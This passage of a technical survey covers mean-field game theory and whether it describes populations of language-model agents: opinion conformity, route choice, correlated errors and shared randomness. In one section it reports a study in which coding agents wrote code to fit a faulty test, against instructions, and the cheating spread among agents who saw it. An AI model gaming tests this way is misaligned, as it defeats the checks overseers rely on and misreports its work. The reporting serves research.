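Suppose people play the gathering game on a street, with half starting around kilometre 0 and half around kilometre 10. Each person gives 90% of the weight to people from her own end and 10% to those from the other end, and with $c = 1$ she walks halfway to the weighted average of where people end up. The two groups end up at 0.83 and 9.17 km on average. If everyone weighted all people equally, they would walk halfway to 5 km, and the groups would end up at 2.5 and 7.5 km on average. With thousands of people at each end, both local averages have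 almost no noise, so almost all the error from using a single average comes from ignoring the network.

*Mean-Field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogeneous Interactions* (2023) treats the two requirements separately, for agents who follow given policies. According to the paper, an approximation that tracks the network is accurate if the weight matrix has a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights). An approximation that ignores the network is accurate if the matrix has a large spectral gap (the difference between its two largest eigenvalues). With a large gap, repeated averaging over neighbours quickly brings everyone to a common value. The gap is 0.2 in the street example and about 1 on a complete graph.

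### Graphons

In a dense graph, each agent is linked to a sizeable share of the population, so the number of links grows like $N^2$. Graphons are the limits of such graphs. Each agent gets a label between 0 and 1, and the graphon $W(u,v)$ is the probability that agents with labels $u$ and $v$ are linked. For the complete graph, $W = 1$ everywhere. For the street, $W$ is 0.9 if both labels lie in the same half of the interval and 0.1 otherwise.

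If $\mu^v_n$ is the distribution of states among agents with label $v$ at step $n$, an agent with label $u$ responds to the neighbourhood distribution

$$z^u_n = \frac{\int_0^1 W(u,v)\,\mu^v_n\,dv}{\int_0^1 W(u,v)\,dv}.$$

A graphon equilibrium consists of a policy $\pi^u$ and a flow $\mu^u$ for every label $u$. Each $\pi^u$ must be optimal against $z^u$, and $\mu^u$ must be the flow that arises when agents with label $u$ use $\pi^u$ while facing $z^u$. The equilibrium of Huang and colleagues has the same structure, with an agent's location as the label.

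As Yardim and He point out, this is still an ordinary mean-field game, because the label can be treated as a part of the agent's state that never changes. But the distribution becomes larger. With five roads and 100 labels, there are 500 shares to track instead of five.

### Why a few neighbours are not enough

Lacker and Soret (2020), in *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs*, analyse a dynamic version of the gathering game in which each agent wants to end up near the average of her neighbours. All agents start at 0 and receive independent noise. Under the mean-field policy, each agent ignores her neighbours and moves back toward 0. They prove that an agent with $d$ neighbours can gain at most order $1/\sqrt d$ by deviating from this policy. The bound is $0.87/\sqrt d$ when noise, horizon and penalty are all set to 1.

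The exact gain in that case is $1/(16d)$, which an agent can achieve by watching her neighbours and moving toward where she expects their average to end up. On a complete graph this gain disappears as the population grows. On a ring it is 1/32, or about 7% of her loss under the mean-field policy, however large the population is.

The true equilibrium on a ring is also more complicated because each agent follows her neighbours, who follow their own neighbours, so her best policy depends on everyone's position. Lacker and Soret solve this game exactly. With the same parameters, their formulas give a variance of about 0.59 for an agent's final position on a very large ring, compared with 0.5 in the mean-field limit, and a correlation of about 0.26 between neighbours.

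Correlations on the ring fall off exponentially with distance, so two randomly chosen agents on a long ring are nearly independent. The empirical distribution therefore still converges to a fixed distribution. But knowing that distribution does not help an agent much, because she cares about her two neighbors, whose average remains random.

The mean-field policy can work even if the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population, as long as it does grow. If each pair of $N$ agents has a link with probability $p$, every agent's number of neighbours grows as long as $pN$ stays above $\log N$ by some fixed factor. If only the average gain has to go to zero, $pN$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. When the expected number of neighbours stays fixed, the theorem gives no guarantee.

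Many real networks are in this last category. In a power-law network, the share of agents with $k$ neighbours is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 2.5$, the average is about 1.9 neighbours, and three quarters of the agents have only one. Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025) explain in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* that graphons, and the two extensions of them that cover moderately sparse networks, require the average number of neighbours to grow without limit. *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (2024) is based on one of these extensions, the graphex.

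For sparser networks, the limit has to describe neighbourhoods instead of one average. A sequence of graphs converges locally if, for every $k$, the probability of each possible network within $k$ links of a randomly chosen agent converges. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2026) describes the limit as a distribution of local environments. The difficulty is that after $t$ steps, events up to $t$ links away can affect an agent, and the number of possible surroundings grows exponentially.

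Fabian and colleagues shorten the calculation by keeping one policy and one distribution for each number of neighbours up to a threshold, and a single policy and distribution for all agents above it. They draw each neighbour's state at random for agents with few neighbours, and use the expected distribution of neighbours' states for well-connected agents. In both cases, they weight agents by their number of links, since agents with more links are more often somebody's neighbour. At $\gamma = 2.5$, only 4% of agents have more than five neighbours, but they make up about a third of all neighbours.

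They compared the predicted distributions with simulations on eight real networks, from about 14,000 to 3.2 million agents. In two epidemic problems, agents decide whether to protect themselves. Agents who recover can catch the disease again in one problem and become immune in the other. In the colouring problem, agents try to reach a target mix of colours while differing in colour from their neighbours. In the rumour problem, they decide whether to pass on what they have heard. The table gives each method's lowest and highest error across the eight networks, where error is the share of agents the method puts in the wrong state, averaged over time.

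| Problem | $L^p$ graphon | Graphex | Fabian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with reinfection | 10–28% | 3.8–10.9% | 1.6–5.0% |
| Epidemic with immunity | 4.9–10% | 1.0–4.6% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Colouring | 34–40% | 4.9–33% | 0.2–1.1% |
| Rumour | 10–23% | 2.7–9.0% | 1.7–5.0% |

Their method was more accurate than both graphon-based methods on every network and problem. Drawing neighbours independently ignores the correlation between an agent and her neighbours. A more detailed calculation that tracks changes in the neighbourhood lowered the error a little further in most of the epidemic tests, but it was too slow for the other two problems.

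Fabian and colleagues also learned policies for a common objective on artificial networks of up to 1,598 agents. After 24 hours of training on the largest network, their method, which learns directly on the network, scored $-11.1$ in the epidemic with reinfection, against $-22.4$ for a standard algorithm in which agents learn independently. The policies depended only on an agent's own state and number of neighbours, so agents couldn't react to a sick neighbour.

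These are cooperative problems, so the results don't show how to find an equilibrium among selfish agents, or among language-model agents that see only a few others' messages. *Mean Field Games and Control on Large Expander Graphs* (2026) studies selfish agents on expanders, graphs in which everyone has few neighbours but no large group is nearly cut off from the rest. Even as the number of agents goes to infinity, each agent's neighbour average there includes only finitely many terms.

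### One player who moves the crowd

Suppose the bridge has an operator who sets a toll every morning, and drivers see the toll before choosing a route. If a toll of $\tau$ is as unpleasant as $\tau$ extra minutes, the two routes are equally good when $10 + 20s + \tau = 20$, so the share of drivers on the bridge is

$$s = \frac12 - \frac{\tau}{20}.$$

The share of drivers who take the bridge falls as the toll rises, so the operator's revenue per driver is $\tau(1/2 - \tau/20)$, which is highest at $\tau = 5$. A quarter of the drivers then take the bridge, which happens to be the share a planner would choose. If the operator treated the share as fixed, as a driver does, it would expect every toll increase to bring in more revenue and would raise the toll without limit.

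Adding a large player changes the equilibrium conditions. A small agent still takes the population flow as given, but the large player must account for how the population will respond to its policy, much like the planner in mean-field control.

The flow also becomes random if the operator's costs vary randomly. When those costs lead it to charge 3 on some days and 7 on others, 35% of drivers use the bridge on the cheap days and 15% on the expensive ones. Adding more drivers does not average this out. Huang introduced these models in 2010, and in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with a Major Player* (2020) calls the randomness of the mean field their crucial feature.

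In the simplest version of Huang's model, the large player has a state $X_0$ with its own noise, the small agents are alike, and their average state is $M$. The modeller first assumes that the average moves according to

$$dM = (a\,M + g\,X_0 + m)\,dt,$$

where $a$, $g$ and $m$ are unknown functions of time. The number $g$ describes how strongly the crowd follows the large player, and it does not shrink as $N$ grows. The solution then takes three steps.

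1. The large player finds its best policy, using its own state and $M$ and allowing for its influence on $M$.
2. A representative small agent finds her best policy, using her own state, $X_0$ and $M$. Nothing she does affects $X_0$ or $M$.
3. The average of many small agents who use this policy must obey the assumed equation, with the same $a$, $g$ and $m$.

An equilibrium is thus a pair of policies together with a rule for how the crowd moves, instead of one policy and one flow.

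Nguyen and Huang (2012), in *Mean Field LQG Games with Mass Behavior Responsive to A Major Player*, trace the effects of a change in the large player's plan. The change shifts the large player's state, which slightly shifts each small agent's state. Because the small agents all shift in the same direction, their average state also moves, and this in turn affects both the large player and the small agents.

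Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, treat agents with finitely many states, like the drivers on five roads. The distribution of the small agents is conditional on what has happened to the large player. An equilibrium is a fixed point of two best replies, one for the large player and one for a small agent. They prove that the resulting policies form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the game with finitely many agents, for everyone including the large player. They contrast this with earlier models in which the large player leads and only the small agents are in equilibrium with one another.

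Researchers have defined and solved games with a large player in several ways. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Huang proved that three of the approaches are equivalent, and Firoozi (2020), in *LQG Mean Field Games with a Major Agent*, showed that Huang's original approach agrees with a probabilistic one.

### Shocks that hit everyone

A snowstorm has the same effect on the crowd as a large player's random decisions, except that nobody chooses it. In the continuous model, common noise adds one more term to each agent's motion:

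$$dX^i = b(X^i,\mu)\,dt + \sigma\,dB^i + \sigma_0\,dB^0 .$$

Each agent has her own $B^i$, but $B^0$ is the same for everyone. Over one unit of time, the noise in the average of $N$ agents has variance

$$\sigma_0^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

If the individual noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the shared noise has variance $\sigma_0^2 = 0.09$, the total noise of any two agents has a correlation of only 0.08, which would be easy to overlook in data on a few people. But the shared noise accounts for more than half the variance of the average over a dozen agents, and 99.9% of it over 10,000.

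The agents now play the gathering game over time, with horizon and penalty both equal to 1. Without the shock, every agent in the limit moves back toward the predicted centre, 0. The last two columns of the table show how much an agent who sees the others can gain by deviating from that policy. The gain is one sixteenth of the variance of the noise in the others' average.

| Agents | Typical noise in the average, no shock | Typical noise in the average, with shock | Gain, no shock | Gain, with shock |
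|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.0006 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.000006 | 0.0056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.00000006 | 0.0056 |

The gain with the shock is under 2% of an agent's total loss, but it does not disappear as the population grows, and it is proportional to the variance of the shock. A better policy, given by the master equation, is to walk toward the crowd's current centre. Since the shock moves everyone by the same amount, it doesn't change anyone's distance from the centre and no longer adds to the agents' losses.

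Conditional on the path of the common shock, the agents become independent in the limit and have the same distribution. Without conditioning on it, they remain correlated, like the drivers whose app tosses a single coin each morning. The flow of population distributions in a mean-field equilibrium with common noise is therefore random. At each time, the population distribution must equal the representative agent's distribution given all common shocks so far, and her policy must be optimal against this random flow.

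Solving such a game requires knowing what agents would do after every possible history of shocks. If it either snows or doesn't on each of 20 days, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, histories, each with its own flow. A policy from the master equation avoids listing these histories because it responds to the current distribution instead.

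## Do mean-field models describe populations of language-model agents?

Mean-field models have described several groups of language-model agents well. In most of these experiments, however, the agents only reacted to one another and had no objective, so the experiments test how a crowd with given policies evolves, which is the subject of propagation of chaos. Where agents did have an objective, researchers compared the crowd's behaviour with a prediction but did not measure how much a single agent could gain by deviating.

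### Agents that follow the majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) ran groups of agents that each held one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and nothing to gain from either opinion.

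Let $m$ be the average opinion, counting one opinion as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\big],$$

which is the Curie-Weiss rule for agents that copy the majority, with one fitted $\beta$ for each model and group size. The curve fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

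When $\beta$ is above 1, a large group can keep a majority, but full agreement is harder. In a group that agrees almost completely, each agent still picks the other opinion with probability about $e^{-2\beta}$, so $N$ agents produce about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters. This number is below one only if $\beta$ is above $\tfrac12\log N$. For most models $\beta$ fell as the group grew, and De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which $\beta$ equals $\tfrac12\log N$. They estimate it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In larger groups, the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with $N$.

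These models date from 2023 and 2024. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of real opinions, again without giving the agents any objective. Models prefer some opinions to others, so the curve needs a second number, the bias $h$:

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big[1 + \tanh(\beta(m+h))\big].$$

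The bias acts like an external field on a magnet. In three models tested at several group sizes, $\beta$ stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew from 20 to 500 agents, and the bias tended to shrink.

The fitted curve predicts when a group can get stuck on the opinion that its members do not favour. This requires $\beta > 1$ and a bias smaller than

$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta} \;-\; \tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta},$$

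which is 0.14 at $\beta = 1.5$ and 0.43 at $\beta = 3$. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini. For example, 50 Gemma agents who started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first. When 90% of them started with the second, nearly every run stayed there. Simulations of 20 opinion pairs per model agreed with the predicted boundary.

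Temporarily adding agents who never change their minds can have the same effect. Adding 35 of them moved the 50 Gemma agents to the opinion they did not favour, and the 50 kept it after the 35 left. For "renewable energy" against fossil fuels, the bias was too strong, and even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, remeasured $\beta$ for six models with the original prompt and without bias. He used a looser criterion for the critical size, where $\beta$ falls to 1 and no majority can last.

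| Model | Full agreement up to about (De Marzo and colleagues) | Lasting majority up to about (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit |

The two criteria can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. DeepSeek's $\beta$ stayed at about 1.9 in groups of every size. By the formula, about 97% of even a very large group would then share one opinion, but groups of more than about 45 agents could not reach full agreement.

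Itkin argues that the critical size is a limit of perception. A majority of 75% had the same effect in lists of any length, and only the response to narrow majorities weakened as the list grew. When he added the total for each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's $\beta$ stopped falling. Two other results complicate this explanation. When asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o did equally well with long and short lists, and the original study had found no major effect of list length on simple counting. So the model can apparently read a long list but makes less use of it when asked for its own opinion.

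Mean-field theory assumes that an agent's policy depends on the fraction of agents in each state and not on the total number of agents, $N$. GPT-4o's policy violated this assumption when the prompt listed every agent individually, but satisfied it when the prompt gave the number of agents in each state.

### What each agent sees

Itkin's main project was to replace language-model agents with ones that need much less computation. For each of eight published simulations, he collected a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, mostly from DeepSeek, and fitted a model with two to twelve parameters to them. He could then simulate a population of any size on a laptop. In most of the eight simulations, the agents react to a description of their situation, for example by deciding whether to stay at home during an epidemic.

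The simplest replacement treats the population as copies of one average agent. Its error depends on what the agents see. If they all see the same population-wide number, such as the inflation rate, only sampling noise remains and the error falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

The error can stop falling as agents are added if each agent misreads the signal slightly in its own way. Suppose the true signal is 0.5, agents' readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 around it, and an agent who reads $g$ acts with probability $g^2$. An agent who reads the signal correctly acts with probability 0.25, but the population average is 0.26, because high readings raise the average more than low readings reduce it. With few agents, random variation hides this difference of 0.01. Beyond about 100 agents, the difference accounts for most of the error, and adding more agents no longer reduces it.

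In general the error levels off at about

$$N^* = \frac{v}{b^2},$$

where $b$ is the shift in the average response due to the private mistakes and $v$ is the variance they cause in one agent's response. Itkin calculated $N^*$ for the households in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which they decide every month whether to work and how much to spend. The spending response was nearly a straight line, and its $N^*$ was about 25,000. The work response was strongly curved, with an $N^*$ of about 29, and its error was the same for 100 agents as for 3,200. A cruder estimate taken directly from the simulations put the second value at about 140. Itkin had predicted that the work error would fall, and he worked out the role of curvature only after it did not.

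This error comes from using the response at the average signal. The agents' mistakes are still independent, so a mean-field model that averages the response over the mistakes would remain accurate for large $N$.

Signals shared within a community are harder to model. If everyone in a community makes the same mistake, adding members does not average it out, so the error falls only as the number of communities grows. Tracking a separate average for each community fixed the model, just as separate distributions do for different types of driver. Itkin repeated the test with thirteen sets of decisions from models by five companies, and twelve showed the same pattern. When agents see only their neighbours on a network, the error depends on the network and can grow with $N$.

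Matching a published result is not always evidence about the agents. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, but Itkin got the same relation from households that decided whether to work by tossing a coin, because output in that simulation is almost exactly a function of the number of people working. Itkin did not rerun the original models, so his replacements mostly reproduce DeepSeek's behavior in the published settings.

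### Agents with something to gain

One of Itkin's eight cases is close to the commuting game. In LLMTraveler, commuters choose a route every day after seeing a weighted average of their past travel times on each. The decisions he collected followed a simple rule in which a commuter becomes more likely to switch as the other route's advantage grows. With 16 commuters and two routes, the average travel time came within 4.7% of the equilibrium value, and the gap shrank as he added commuters. Under the fitted rule, commuters switched about half the time even when both routes were equally fast. Although the average was close to equilibrium, some commuters may still have been able to save time by choosing differently.

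In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) told agents to maximise their own points. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, so it can be in any of 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded the probability that a model picks each word in each state, which let them simulate large populations without querying the model again.

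Their mean-field equation tracks the share $x_k$ of agents in memory state $k$:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i\,x_j\,P_k(i,j).$$

Here $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ ends up in state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$. The first term removes agents who leave state $k$, and the sum adds those who arrive.

If everyone uses the same word, nobody gains by using the other, so agreement on either word is a Nash equilibrium. Chance decides which word small populations settle on, but the agents' policies decide it in larger ones. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African", but the share of runs that ended in agreement on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every simulation that reached agreement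 chose the word that the equation predicts. Large Llama populations failed to agree at all for two pairs of words, which the equation also explained.

The mean-field equation therefore selected an equilibrium from fixed policies the models already had. Flint and colleagues did not test whether those policies were best replies on the path to that equilibrium.

### A written summary as the mean field

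In the experiments with two opinions, one number describes the population. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a short text to describe the population in an online discussion. One language model summarises the population's recent behaviour. A second model receives that summary and one user's profile, and writes what the user would post. The first model updates the summary after each batch of users has posted. The first summary uses real posts from the beginning of the discussion.

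Both models were trained on data from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The first learned to keep information that helps predict the next posts and drop the rest, and the second learned to reproduce what real users wrote. The simulated users imitate people and do not optimise anything, so the method borrows the idea of a mean field but does not look for an equilibrium.

Mi and colleagues tested the method by comparing real and simulated posts on features such as sentiment and stance. They measured the difference by relative entropy, which is zero for a perfect match. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given only the user's profile and the topic. Adding the most recent or most popular posts worsened the score to about 1.3. Adding the summary lowered it to 0.65, and training lowered it further to 0.51, which is 47% below the score without information about others.

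Larger models did worse. Without training, the summary method scored 1.65 with GPT-4o mini and 1.28 with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, because their simulated users were too much alike. The summary may add to this problem, since every user in a batch reads the same text. A mistake in it affects them all, and simulating more users does not average it out.

### Behaviour that spreads between neighbours

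Agents that work together may see the work of only a few of the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed 256 coding agents in networks where each could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. The programming problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The agents had no stake in one another's results, so they were not playing a game, but they influenced one another through the code they read and, in some networks, through warnings from the honest agents.

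Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Without warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating, because 11% is about 21 of the 191 live agents in a network, and only six could see the planted cheater's code in the first round. Seeing honest teammates fail may also lead agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, compared with none of those who saw no submissions.

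The average share of cheaters in the population is a poor guide to what an agent will do, because seeing a single cheat has such a large effect. In a smaller experiment with the same model, one accepted cheat in view raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. If 5% of agents cheat and they are scattered at random, about 26% of agents have a cheater among their six neighbours, but fewer do if the cheaters are next to one another. Consistent with this, cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, although Vaid had too few networks to be sure of the difference. Adding agents does not solve the problem, because each agent still has six neighbours.

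The spread of cheating also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In Vaid's smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Are copies of one model independent?

Weakly coupled agents become independent only if each has its own source of randomness. Copies of one language model have the same weights and often receive much of the same input.

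In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of four copies of a language model. Each copy decided whether to participate in an activity, without communicating, and the group shared a loss of $(f - 1/3)^2$, where $f$ is the fraction that participated. If every copy participated independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss would be 0.056.

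Each prompt also contained an irrelevant identifier, a long random string. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a number and to participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked well when each copy had a different random identifier, with a loss close to 0.05. When all four copies had the same identifier, they made the same choice in about 90% of groups, compared with about 20% for independent agents, and the loss rose to about 0.2. Testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem, because the average participation rate hardly changed.

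Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. Copies with a shared identifier still all made the same choice in 61% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini. But when each copy received its own random number between 0 and 1, it participated if and only if that number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers.

In this game, $N$ independent agents lose $2/(9N)$, while agents who always act together lose $2/9$ however many there are. Agents who act together are like the drivers whose navigation app tosses a single coin each morning. The same problem would affect any equilibrium in which agents randomise. If a fleet of identical agents has to split evenly between the bridge and the tunnel but they all base their choice on a shared identifier, they could all take the same road, so the designer should give each one a private random number.

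Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to two-choice questions. The agents bet by a fixed rule whenever their confidence exceeded the market price, so they were not optimising their trades. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70. Copies of four small models that answered separately had an average correlation of 0.68, so the market was not the cause.

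In a large group, the variance of the share of correct answers is approximately the covariance between two agents' correctness. If each agent is right with probability $p$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, this covariance is $p(1-p)\rho$, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes. With $p$ and $\rho$ both equal to 0.7, the share has a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points across questions, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. For a thousand independent agents, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points.

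Begin and colleagues convert the correlation $\rho$ between $N$ agents into an equivalent number of independent agents, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, whose average would have the same variance. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.37 independent forecasters, and adding more copies can't raise that number above $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. In the experiment, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% for 5 to 40 agents, while a single agent reached 70%.

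Copies of a language model that answer separately are independent on any one question. Their errors are correlated across questions only because some questions are harder for the language model than others. A mean-field model can therefore predict what share of a large population will give each answer to a given question. Asking more copies gives a more precise estimate of how the language model tends to answer, but it doesn't make the language model more likely to be right.

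Begin and colleagues found that training on human preferences strengthens the correlation, which rose from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. Mixing different models helps only somewhat. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, so ten of them count as about 2.2 independent forecasters. These models are small or old by current standards, and the questions target common misconceptions, which may make the correlations larger than usual.

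Other studies found shared errors between different models. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so using better models may not reduce shared errors.

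Trading agents should all respond to the same news, so acting alike is not always an error. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) separates this response from other shared behavior by estimating how each agent responds to the observable state of the market, then correlating the residuals across agents. A shared residual acts as common noise on the market, so adding traders does not average it out.
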